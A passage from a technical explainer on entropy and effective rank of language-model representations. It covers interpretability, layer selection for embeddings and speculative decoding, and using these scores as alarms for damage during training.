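Now rotate the layer so that the same concepts become

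(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, ½, −½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½).

After the rotation, every neuron is involved in every concept, and someone who examines the neurons one at a time will find no clear pattern. But rotation never changes the score, so the effective rank is still 4.

The layer can also store eight concepts as four opposite pairs. The first neuron is 1 for one concept and −1 for another, and the other neurons work the same way. If all eight concepts are equally common, each direction again has a quarter of the spread, so the effective rank is 4 even though the number of concepts has doubled. A probe or sparse autoencoder can still separate the two concepts in each pair by their sign.

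Choosing a different formula doesn't help, because all the formulas agree when the shares are equal. Centring lowers the score to 3 for the first two arrangements and leaves it at 4 for the opposite pairs, but the rotation still doesn't change the score.

The score can also change while interpretability stays the same. If the first of the original four concepts accounts for 97 percent of the tokens and the others for 1 percent each, the effective rank falls to 1.18, even though each neuron still represents one concept.

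| What the layer contains | Number of concepts | What one neuron responds to | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| One concept per neuron | 4 | One concept | 4 |
| The same concepts, rotated | 4 | All four concepts | 4 |
| Opposite pairs | 8 | Two concepts, with opposite signs | 4 |
| One concept per neuron, one very common | 4 | One concept | 1.18 |
| Random noise, equal in all directions | 0 | Nothing a person can name | 4 |

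*Statistical Characteristics of Deep Representations* (2018) finds no clear relationship between rank and sparsity, which is how few neurons are active at once. Each input may activate only a few neurons while all the inputs together use every dimension, as in the first row of the table. A layer can also have a low rank but many active neurons if those neurons are strongly correlated.

The rotation matters less for someone who studies features instead of neurons, because a sparse autoencoder can learn the rotated directions. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for methods that separate concepts, reports that every method it considers except the sparse autoencoder uses an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the hidden states. Such a method can make individual coordinates match concepts much better without changing the layer's score.

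The formula gives different information when applied to feature activations instead of hidden states. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) computes effective rank from how often pairs of features are active together, to measure how varied the use of the dictionary is. For the eight concepts in opposite pairs, a perfect sparse autoencoder would have eight features that never activate together, so this version of the score would be 8, the number of concepts. But it matches that number only after someone has found the right features.

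Token entropy, a different measure, does seem to be related to interpretability. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that it strongly predicts a feature's interpretability score. But token entropy describes the tokens that activate a single feature, so this result isn't evidence about matrix-based entropy.

With real prompts, a low score may also come from the BOS token alone. Wang and colleagues exclude this token when they train sparse autoencoders. A middle layer's score may therefore mostly describe a vector that the features were not trained on.

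### Raising entropy through training

Changing the score deliberately and checking whether interpretability changes too would be a stronger test than comparing layers. Arefin, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024) did the first half of this experiment in *Seq-VCR*. They noticed that prompt entropy dropped in the intermediate layers of GPT-2 Small on multiplication problems. They suspected that this kept the model from storing carried digits and intermediate results, so they added a penalty to the training loss that encourages more varied representations.

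For each position in the sequence, they compute a covariance matrix C across the examples in a training batch. The penalty is the average, over positions and coordinates k, of

λ₁ max(0, 1 − √(Cₖₖ + η)) + λ₂ Σ Cₖⱼ²

where the sum covers all other coordinates j, η is a small constant, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two terms. (They are not eigenvalues.) The first term penalises coordinates that vary too little between examples. The second penalises correlations between coordinates.

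The penalty works on differences between examples, not between the tokens of one example, so it doesn't guarantee higher prompt entropy. In GPT-2, the penalty applies to a learned projection of the hidden states, so part of any reduction in it can come from the projection rescaling directions. But Arefin and colleagues found higher prompt entropy in the intermediate layers after training.

They combined the penalty with two pause tokens, which have no content but give the model extra computation before it answers. The table shows how often GPT-2 Small got the whole answer right.

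| Training method | Four-digit multiplication | Five-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 25% | 0% |
| Pause tokens | 28% | 0% |
| Seq-VCR | 52% | 0% |
| Seq-VCR and pause tokens | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Written-out reasoning steps | 100% | 100% |

On five-digit problems, the penalty alone raised entropy but not accuracy. So higher entropy was not enough to solve the task, though it may have allowed the model to use the pause tokens. On two other tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers, the penalty worked about as well without pause tokens.

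The benefits were smaller outside such tasks. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 19.1 percent to 19.8 percent with the penalty, and to 20.2 percent with both the penalty and pause tokens. Written-out reasoning reached 43.7 percent. If the researchers used the standard test set of about 1,300 problems, gains this small could easily be due to chance. When they trained GPT-2 Small from scratch on web text, the penalty increased average entropy by 3 to 5 percent and left perplexity about the same.

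Arefin and colleagues measured entropy, accuracy, perplexity and speed, but not interpretability. The penalty also gives us little reason to expect neurons to become more interpretable. Once the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, any rotation leaves the penalty unchanged, so it can't favour an arrangement in which each neuron represents one concept.

### Training for compression and sparsity

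Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, did measure interpretability. They built a language model called CRATE whose layers approximately maximise

R(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀ − Rᶜ(Z; U)

where Z contains the token vectors and λ sets the strength of the middle term. R(Z) is the coding rate, an estimate of how many bits it takes to store the vectors to a given precision. Like entropy, it depends only on the spectrum, and it is higher when the vectors spread over more directions. Rᶜ is the coding rate after projecting the tokens onto a set of small subspaces U, and ‖Z‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries. The model therefore compresses tokens within the subspaces, keeps the whole collection spread out, and uses few neurons at a time.

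One language model explained each neuron's activations, and another used the explanation to predict them. A neuron's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activations, apparently multiplied by 100. The table shows averages across layers, excluding the final layer in models with more than one layer.

| Number of layers | CRATE, strongest and random passages | GPT-2, strongest and random passages | CRATE, random passages only | GPT-2, random passages only |
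|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 8.8 | 4.8 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 3.6 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 8.0 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 2.7 |

CRATE's neurons were more interpretable than GPT-2's at every model size except the one-layer one, though all the scores were low and the gap on the combined test was small at 12 layers. CRATE was also worse at predicting text. Bai and Ma checked whether that could explain its advantage by testing a checkpoint from halfway through training. The checkpoint was worse at predicting text, but its neurons were also less interpretable, so poor prediction alone doesn't seem to make neurons more interpretable.

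This is the best evidence that compressing representations can make neurons clearer, but it doesn't show that low entropy does. CRATE's objective rewards a high overall coding rate, and the main text doesn't report matrix-based entropy. The improvement may also come from sparsity, which the entropy score doesn't measure. In the four-concept example, the rotation raises the number of nonzero entries from 4 to 16 but leaves the effective rank and coding rate unchanged. CRATE also differs from GPT-2 in its attention step and number of parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one part of the objective.

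Whether a change appears to make features more interpretable can also depend on the test. Adding a sparse autoencoder to CRATE lowered its interpretability score by 10.2 points on the combined test but raised it by 34.8 points on a test with shorter passages.

A more direct experiment would be to train several copies of one model with the Seq-VCR penalty at different strengths, including zero, and then train the same kind of sparse autoencoder at the same layer of each. Raters who don't know which copy a feature came from would rate the interpretability of the same number of live features from each copy. The researchers would compute entropy on the tokens used to train the autoencoders, excluding the BOS token, and report each copy's prediction loss and share of dead features. Repeating the experiment with different random seeds would show how much the ratings vary at the same penalty strength.

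## Using the score to choose layers and monitor training

A score can be useful even without a proven link to probing accuracy or interpretability, if it leads to good decisions. Researchers have used entropy and effective rank to choose layers, to follow a model through pretraining, and to look for damage during later training. In each use, the score has to outperform a simple alternative, such as always choosing the same depth or tracking the model's loss (its average prediction error) on text kept out of training.

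### The lowest-entropy rule

In the slides for their July 2025 talk at ICML, a machine learning conference, Skean and colleagues advised people who use autoregressive transformers to try the layers between 20 and 70 percent of the model's depth and to measure prompt entropy to find the best ones. For people without labelled data, they recommended the layer with the lowest entropy. According to the slides, this improves performance by 5 to 10 percent with no further training. It also saves computation, because the model can stop at the chosen layer.

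Following this advice means running the model on a few hundred typical texts, averaging each layer's prompt entropy over those texts, and using the hidden states of the layer with the lowest average.

The slides don't describe any test in which the researchers used entropy to choose a layer. The promised gain is similar to one in their 2024 study, where Pythia-410M's best layer outperformed its last by about 7 percent in relative terms, but they needed labelled tasks to find that layer.

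Choosing the layer at the lowest point of the compression valley also has a weakness when the BOS token dominates. The rule then selects the layer where that token's vector is longest relative to the others, regardless of what the other tokens contain. In a model like Llama 3 8B, where entropy is near zero in most layers, very small differences in relative length can decide which layer is chosen.

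### How label-free choices perform on real tasks

*The Router Within* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the lowest-entropy rule in a working system, GAVEL, which helps an AI agent choose from a library of skills. Each skill is a document with instructions for a particular kind of task. GAVEL uses two trained linear maps to transform the hidden states of the task's tokens and the stored hidden states for each skill, then compares them. In Qwen3-32B, entropy was lowest after 45 of the 64 layers, or about 70 percent of the depth.

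The lowest-entropy layer worked best of the six depths at which the researchers trained the maps, but it was the second worst of 34 when they compared raw hidden states by cosine similarity. This may be because a trained map can shrink a dominant direction that carries no useful information, while cosine similarity gives that direction the most weight. The slides' advice is aimed at people who use embeddings as they are, and for them the lowest-entropy layer could be a poor choice. The success with trained maps is also limited evidence for the rule, since a random choice among six depths would find the best one a sixth of the time.

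Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared more criteria for choosing a layer in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*. They trained small neural networks to detect hallucinations (fluent but false or inconsistent answers) from the hidden state of the answer's last token. The best layer was always an intermediate one, but its position varied a lot between models and datasets, so using a fixed depth can miss it.

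The study tested choosing layers by highest RankMe, lowest curvature and highest intrinsic dimension, along with three criteria based on how the detector trains. None of the criteria consistently picked good layers. They did not include lowest prompt entropy, so the study doesn't directly test the advice in the slides. It does show that a high RankMe, which Garrido and colleagues linked to better image models, is not a reliable way to choose layers for this task.

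Wang and colleagues had more success with a rule based on the shape of the intrinsic dimension curve. The curve often has one peak in the middle layers and a second, higher one near the end. They suggest that the first peak reflects abstract meaning and the second reflects surface details that return as the model prepares its prediction. Their rule selects the layer at the first peak, but skips it if the curve then climbs steadily to a higher value within a set number of layers. The rule consistently selected the best layer or one close to it. Because they designed it after examining such curves, it still needs testing on models and tasks they did not use to design it.

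The choice of token mattered too. Reading the hidden state at the end of the answer's first sentence, instead of the end of the whole answer, improved every detection method tested. Someone who chooses a layer carefully but reads it at a noisy token may lose much of the benefit.

The most favourable result for effective rank comes from *VidVec* (2026), which uses models that process both video and text to match videos with descriptions. It uses the eigenvalue effective rank of each layer's embeddings to choose a layer. Across five models, the chosen layers were on average 0.2 percentage points worse than the best ones at ranking the correct match first. For one model, the selection took under two minutes on 497 text-video pairs, and the chosen layer also worked well on other datasets.

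Such a small gap should be compared with the gap from choosing a layer at a fixed depth. If many neighbouring layers perform almost as well as the best one, choosing any of them gives a small gap, with or without a score. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) gives an example using embeddings built from value vectors, which hold the content that tokens pass to one another through attention. In Llama 2 7B, groups of layers from the second half of the network all worked well. Based on this result and the usual extent of the compression valley, the paper recommends the layers between 50 and 85 percent of the depth for any model, so its method doesn't require measuring entropy.

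### ELSI and the search for high entropy

Goel and colleagues look for layers with high entropy instead. They apply this to speculative decoding, a way to make a large language model generate text faster. A small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass, so it needs fewer passes when it accepts more tokens in each one.

Draft models work better when they can read the large model's hidden states. A widely used method, EAGLE-3, joins the hidden states of three layers end to end and lets the draft model learn a projection of the result. By default, it takes one layer near the start, one in the middle and one near the end. ELSI, short for Entropy-based Layer Set Iteration, chooses the layers by entropy:

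1. Compute the order-1 entropy of each layer from the 32 averaged rows described earlier, and keep the layers with the highest values.
2. Add further layers to each of these, join the hidden states and compute the entropy of the combined matrix.
3. Keep the sets with the highest entropy and repeat until they have the desired size.

Goel and colleagues present this search as a way to avoid trying every combination. A model with 36 layers has 7,140 possible sets of three. Training a draft model for each would be impractical, but a computer could easily score them all. Joining hidden states end to end adds the layers' Gram matrices, so the matrix for layers 5, 23 and 35 is K₅ + K₂₃ + K₃₅. Each sum is only a 32 × 32 matrix, and finding the eigenvalues of all 7,140 would take seconds.

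The table shows the entropy of each set and the average number of tokens accepted per pass, for one of the four decoding settings tested.

| Layers given to the draft model | Qwen3-4B, entropy | Qwen3-4B, tokens | Llama 3.1 8B, entropy | Llama 3.1 8B, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.044 | 4.00 | 0.530 | 4.40 |
| Default three layers | 0.441 | 4.20 | 0.687 | 4.64 |
| ELSI, one layer | 0.469 | 4.24 | 0.718 | 4.58 |
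| ELSI, two layers | 0.625 | 4.28 | 0.824 | 4.58 |
| ELSI, three layers | 0.627 | 4.29 | 0.910 | 4.59 |

In Qwen3-4B, higher entropy goes with more accepted tokens. ELSI's three layers beat the default three by 1.6 to 2.2 percent across the four settings, and a single well-chosen layer does about as well as the default three. The third layer adds almost nothing to either the entropy or the number of accepted tokens.

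The pattern does not hold in Llama 3.1 8B. The default layers have much lower entropy than ELSI's three, but the large model accepts about 1 percent more tokens with the default layers. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of Llama's layers, which makes the choice less important. A single layer chosen by ELSI still reaches about 99 percent of the default's performance, so using just one could save some computation.

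They also trained a draft model for Qwen3-4B on the lowest-entropy set, layers 0, 1 and 35. They report that this set consistently had the lowest acceptance rate. It was the worst of the three-layer sets, but in their results the last layer alone did slightly worse on average in all four settings. In the setting shown in the table, the low-entropy set averaged 4.04 tokens and the last layer 4.00.

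This control can't separate the effect of entropy from that of depth. It consists of the last layer, which performs poorly alone, and two layers so close to the input that they have processed little context. A stronger test would compare high-entropy and low-entropy sets of layers from similar depths.

ELSI also uses depth directly, searching only the second half of the network when it selects a single layer. The researchers added this condition because Llama's first layer has high entropy too.

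### Why the rules point in opposite directions

The slides recommend low entropy and ELSI seeks high entropy partly because they compute entropy from different rows. Prompt entropy compares the tokens of one prompt, while ELSI's rows are averages over many texts, so a layer could have low prompt entropy and still score high on ELSI's measure.

The two uses also require different properties in a layer. An embedding has to place texts with similar meanings close together. A few strong directions are enough for this if they carry the meaning, and low entropy may then indicate that the layer has suppressed irrelevant details. A draft model has to predict the large model's next tokens, which can depend on many small details of the text, so it benefits little from three layers that all repeat the same dominant direction.

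This reasoning makes both preferences plausible but doesn't guarantee either. Strong directions can also be irrelevant to meaning, and a draft model's learned projection can amplify useful information in weak directions.

The highest-entropy and lowest-entropy rules can select layers at similar depths. The highest-entropy single layer in Qwen3-4B was 81 percent of the way through the model, and the lowest-entropy layer in Qwen3-32B was 70 percent of the way through. The models and measurements differ, so this comparison is only suggestive, but both rules may work partly because they avoid the first layers and the last one.

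### Following a model through pretraining

The same scores can also track one layer during training. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) did this for OLMo-2 and Pythia models in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. (This is not the Li who studied the features of Gemma-2-2b.) At each checkpoint, they ran the model on 15,000 passages of web text and took the last token's hidden state at the last layer. They call their score RankMe but compute it from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, so it is the eigenvalue effective rank.

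The loss fell almost steadily during training, while the effective rank went through three phases:

- **Collapse.** The rank fell rapidly at the start, while the learning rate was still rising. The models produced repetitive text that ignored the context.
- **Expansion.** The rank then grew two- to threefold. The models' predictions became more like those of an n-gram model, which predicts the next token from how often short sequences occur in the training data.
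- **Compression.** The rank fell again as a few directions took up more of the variance. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, improved mostly in this phase.

The researchers found the same phases in intermediate layers. The steady fall in Pythia-410M's prompt entropy during training looks different from these phases, probably largely because Li and colleagues compared the last tokens of different passages instead of the tokens within a single passage.

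To investigate what causes the phases, Li and colleagues analysed a much simpler model with linear features. It went through all three phases when some tokens were much more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than tokens in its vocabulary. The common tokens separated first, and the representations spread out. Rare tokens then had to share the existing directions, and the strongest directions grew fastest. When either condition was missing, the compression phase disappeared. Both conditions hold for language models, so this is a reasonable explanation, although a transformer is far more complicated.

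A falling effective rank late in pretraining does not by itself show that a model is improving. Across the checkpoints of each of six models, effective rank had a correlation of between −0.62 and −0.89 with accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. But accuracy improved during both expansion and compression, so the sign of the correlation depends partly on how many checkpoints come from each phase. As with neighbouring layers, the similarity between neighbouring checkpoints also makes the reported significance too strong.

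Another of their experiments raises doubts about what the score measures. When they kept only the 10 strongest directions of Pythia-1B's representations, accuracy on SciQ fell from 83.8 to 22.5 percent, which is about chance. Removing those 10 directions and keeping the rest gave 84.9 percent. They argue from this for measures that cover the whole spectrum. The eigenvalue effective rank does include every direction, but it gives the most weight to the strongest ones, which could be removed here without lowering accuracy.

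They also followed the Llama-based model Tülu 3.1 8B through three stages of post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The rank rose during supervised fine-tuning on example answers and during direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. It fell during reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. After this last stage, the model solved more competition maths problems than before when given 16 attempts at each, but fewer when given 256. The researchers suggest that compression accompanies a loss of variety in the answers, but stress that their findings are mainly correlational.

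### Comparing finished models with Diff-eRank

Before this work, Wei and colleagues proposed Diff-eRank to compare finished models. It is the drop in effective rank from an untrained model to its trained counterpart. To compute effective rank, they centre the token vectors, scale each to the same length, average the entropy over many texts, and then take the exponential.

The value also increased with model size in the Cerebras-GPT and OpenELM families, as it did in OPT. But larger models within a family also have lower loss and higher accuracy, so almost any quantity that grows with size will seem to predict performance.

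The trend also depended on the layer. On a collection of instructions, Diff-eRank at the last layer rose from 54.4 in the smallest OPT model to 89.8 in the largest. At the first layer it fell from 73.1 to 41.8, and at the middle layer it fell and then partly recovered. Wei and colleagues argue that the last layer contains the most complete information, but a trend that appears at only one of three layers is weak support for Diff-eRank as a general measure of model quality.

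The Diff-eRank paper doesn't track the score through training. Li and colleagues' results suggest this could matter, because a model can improve during the expansion phase, when its effective rank rises. If the tokens within a text behave like the last tokens of different texts, Diff-eRank would fall during this phase even as the model improved.

### Damage that raises the score

Developers often continue to train a finished model on new data, which can make it worse at things it already did well. A falling score might warn of this, because studies of image models associate failure with collapse into fewer directions. Wang tested this by training Qwen3-0.6B further in four ways, with three random seeds each. After 1,000 steps, he measured the loss on 256 passages not used in training and computed the scores from the normalised token vectors of the last layer.

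| Training | Held-out loss | Centred RankMe | Effective rank of the covariance matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.530 | 812.6 | 174.8 |
| Learning rate 15 times higher, no warm-up | 3.153 | Lower by 3.6 standard deviations | 183.2 |
| Eight examples repeated throughout | 4.429 | 877.9 | 329.2 |
| One category of question only | 2.586 | 816.4 | 179.4 |

Repeating eight examples during training did by far the most damage. The loss was 75 percent higher than after normal training, raising perplexity from about 13 to 84. Yet centred RankMe increased and the effective rank almost doubled, so choosing the model with the highest rank would have selected the worst one.

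The variance spread out in the repeated-data runs. The largest eigenvalue fell from 84.8 to 74.5 while the total variance rose from 650 to 820, so the strongest direction's share of the variance dropped from 13 to 9 percent. Wang doesn't claim to know why.

A high learning rate had the opposite effect, lowering centred RankMe. The effective rank rose slightly, but variation between seeds could explain the rise. Training on one category of question barely changed the loss, and Wang doesn't count it as damage.

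The average cosine similarity between tokens fell in all three altered regimes, and it was the only measure that moved in the same direction in all of them. The fall means the tokens became less alike, whereas the literature on image models usually treats growing similarity as the warning sign. Similarity also fell in the almost undamaged runs, so a drop alone doesn't show that anything has gone wrong.

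### Testing the score as an alarm

Damage can move the score either way, so Wang built an alarm that responds to both rises and falls. He first trained the model normally for 300 steps with each of three seeds. He then continued from each checkpoint for 600 steps in four ways: normally, with a high learning rate, with repeated examples, and on GSM8K maths problems at eight times the usual learning rate. The alarm therefore had to detect a change from a known starting point.

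It monitored five measures every 10 steps, including centred RankMe, the effective rank and the average cosine similarity. For increases in a measure, it kept the running total

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5)

where zₜ is the measure's current distance from its normal average, in standard deviations. A second total, with −zₜ in place of zₜ, tracked decreases. A steady deviation of 2 standard deviations adds 1.5 to the total at every measurement, while deviations below 0.5 never accumulate. The alarm went off when any of the ten totals passed its threshold.

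Wang set the thresholds using the normal runs of two seeds and tested the alarm on the third, rotating through all three. He compared it with a simple alarm that went off when the held-out loss rose 3 standard deviations above its normal average. The table shows the number of steps until each alarm.

| | High learning rate | Repeated examples | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm based on all five measures | 10–20 | 20–30 | 20–60 |
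| Alarm based only on a fall in centred RankMe | 10–20 | Never | 20–30 in two runs, never in the third |
| Alarm based on held-out loss | 10 | 20–30 | 10 |

The combined alarm detected the damage in all nine cases. It went off before the loss alarm in only one case, by 10 steps, at the same time in two, and later in six. The one-sided alarm never detected repeated examples, although these did the most damage.

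The score's main advantage over probing accuracy is that it needs no labels, but the loss shares this advantage, which makes the loss hard to improve on. The next token in ordinary text serves as the label, so measuring the loss takes the same unlabelled text and the same run of the model as computing the score.

False alarms were a bigger problem, because the combined alarm also went off in all three normal test runs, after 60, 460 and 450 steps, while the loss alarm never did. After seeing these first results, Wang tried measuring each run relative to its own starting point, but this prevented only one of the false alarms.

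Two normal runs are too few to set the thresholds. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 5 percent across ten tests, a standard method limits each test's chance to 0.5 percent. With two runs, a test's measured false alarm rate can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. Checking a rate of 0.5 percent would take hundreds of normal runs, which few developers could afford.

The score could still help diagnose a problem that already shows in the loss. Repeated examples raised centred RankMe from the beginning, while a high learning rate lowered it at first. Training on maths problems also lowered it at first in two of the three runs, but it ended above its starting value in all three, so the diagnosis depends on when you measure the score.

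The maths runs also show that a change in the score isn't necessarily bad. The model's loss on new maths problems fell from 1.40 to 1.10, while its loss on the original type of text rose from 2.58 to 2.98. Whether that trade is acceptable depends on what the developer wants from the model, which can't be determined from the spectrum.

All these results come from one model with 0.6 billion parameters and one set of test passages. The damage that raised the rank came from one extreme cause, repeating eight examples. Larger models or milder repetition could behave differently. Still, one clear exception is enough to show that a falling rank can't be treated as a general sign of damage, or a rising rank as a general sign of health.

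### Rules for using the score

- **Compare the chosen layer with a fixed depth.** Before relying on entropy to choose a layer, check whether it does better than always taking, say, the layer two thirds of the way through. Use tasks that played no part in designing the rule.
- **Use labels if there are any.** With 500 labelled examples, the standard error of an accuracy of 70 percent is about 2 points. That is enough to rule out clearly bad layers, and the score can help decide which layers to test first.
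- **Settle on high or low entropy in advance.** The choice should come from a test with the same kind of rows and the same use of the hidden states. A result for embeddings doesn't carry over to draft models.
- **Check whether the first token decides the result.** Recompute the score without that token's row, and with normalised tokens, to see whether the same layer still wins.
- **Keep the measurement fixed during training.** Use the same passages, layer, formula and treatment of the rows at every checkpoint, and compare the result with a normal run at the same step.
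- **Watch the held-out loss first.** Include text that represents the abilities the model should keep. If the loss rises, changes in the score in either direction may help to explain why.
- **Test any alarm on normal runs that didn't set its thresholds.** Report how often it goes off there, and don't let it stop training automatically until that rate is acceptably low.
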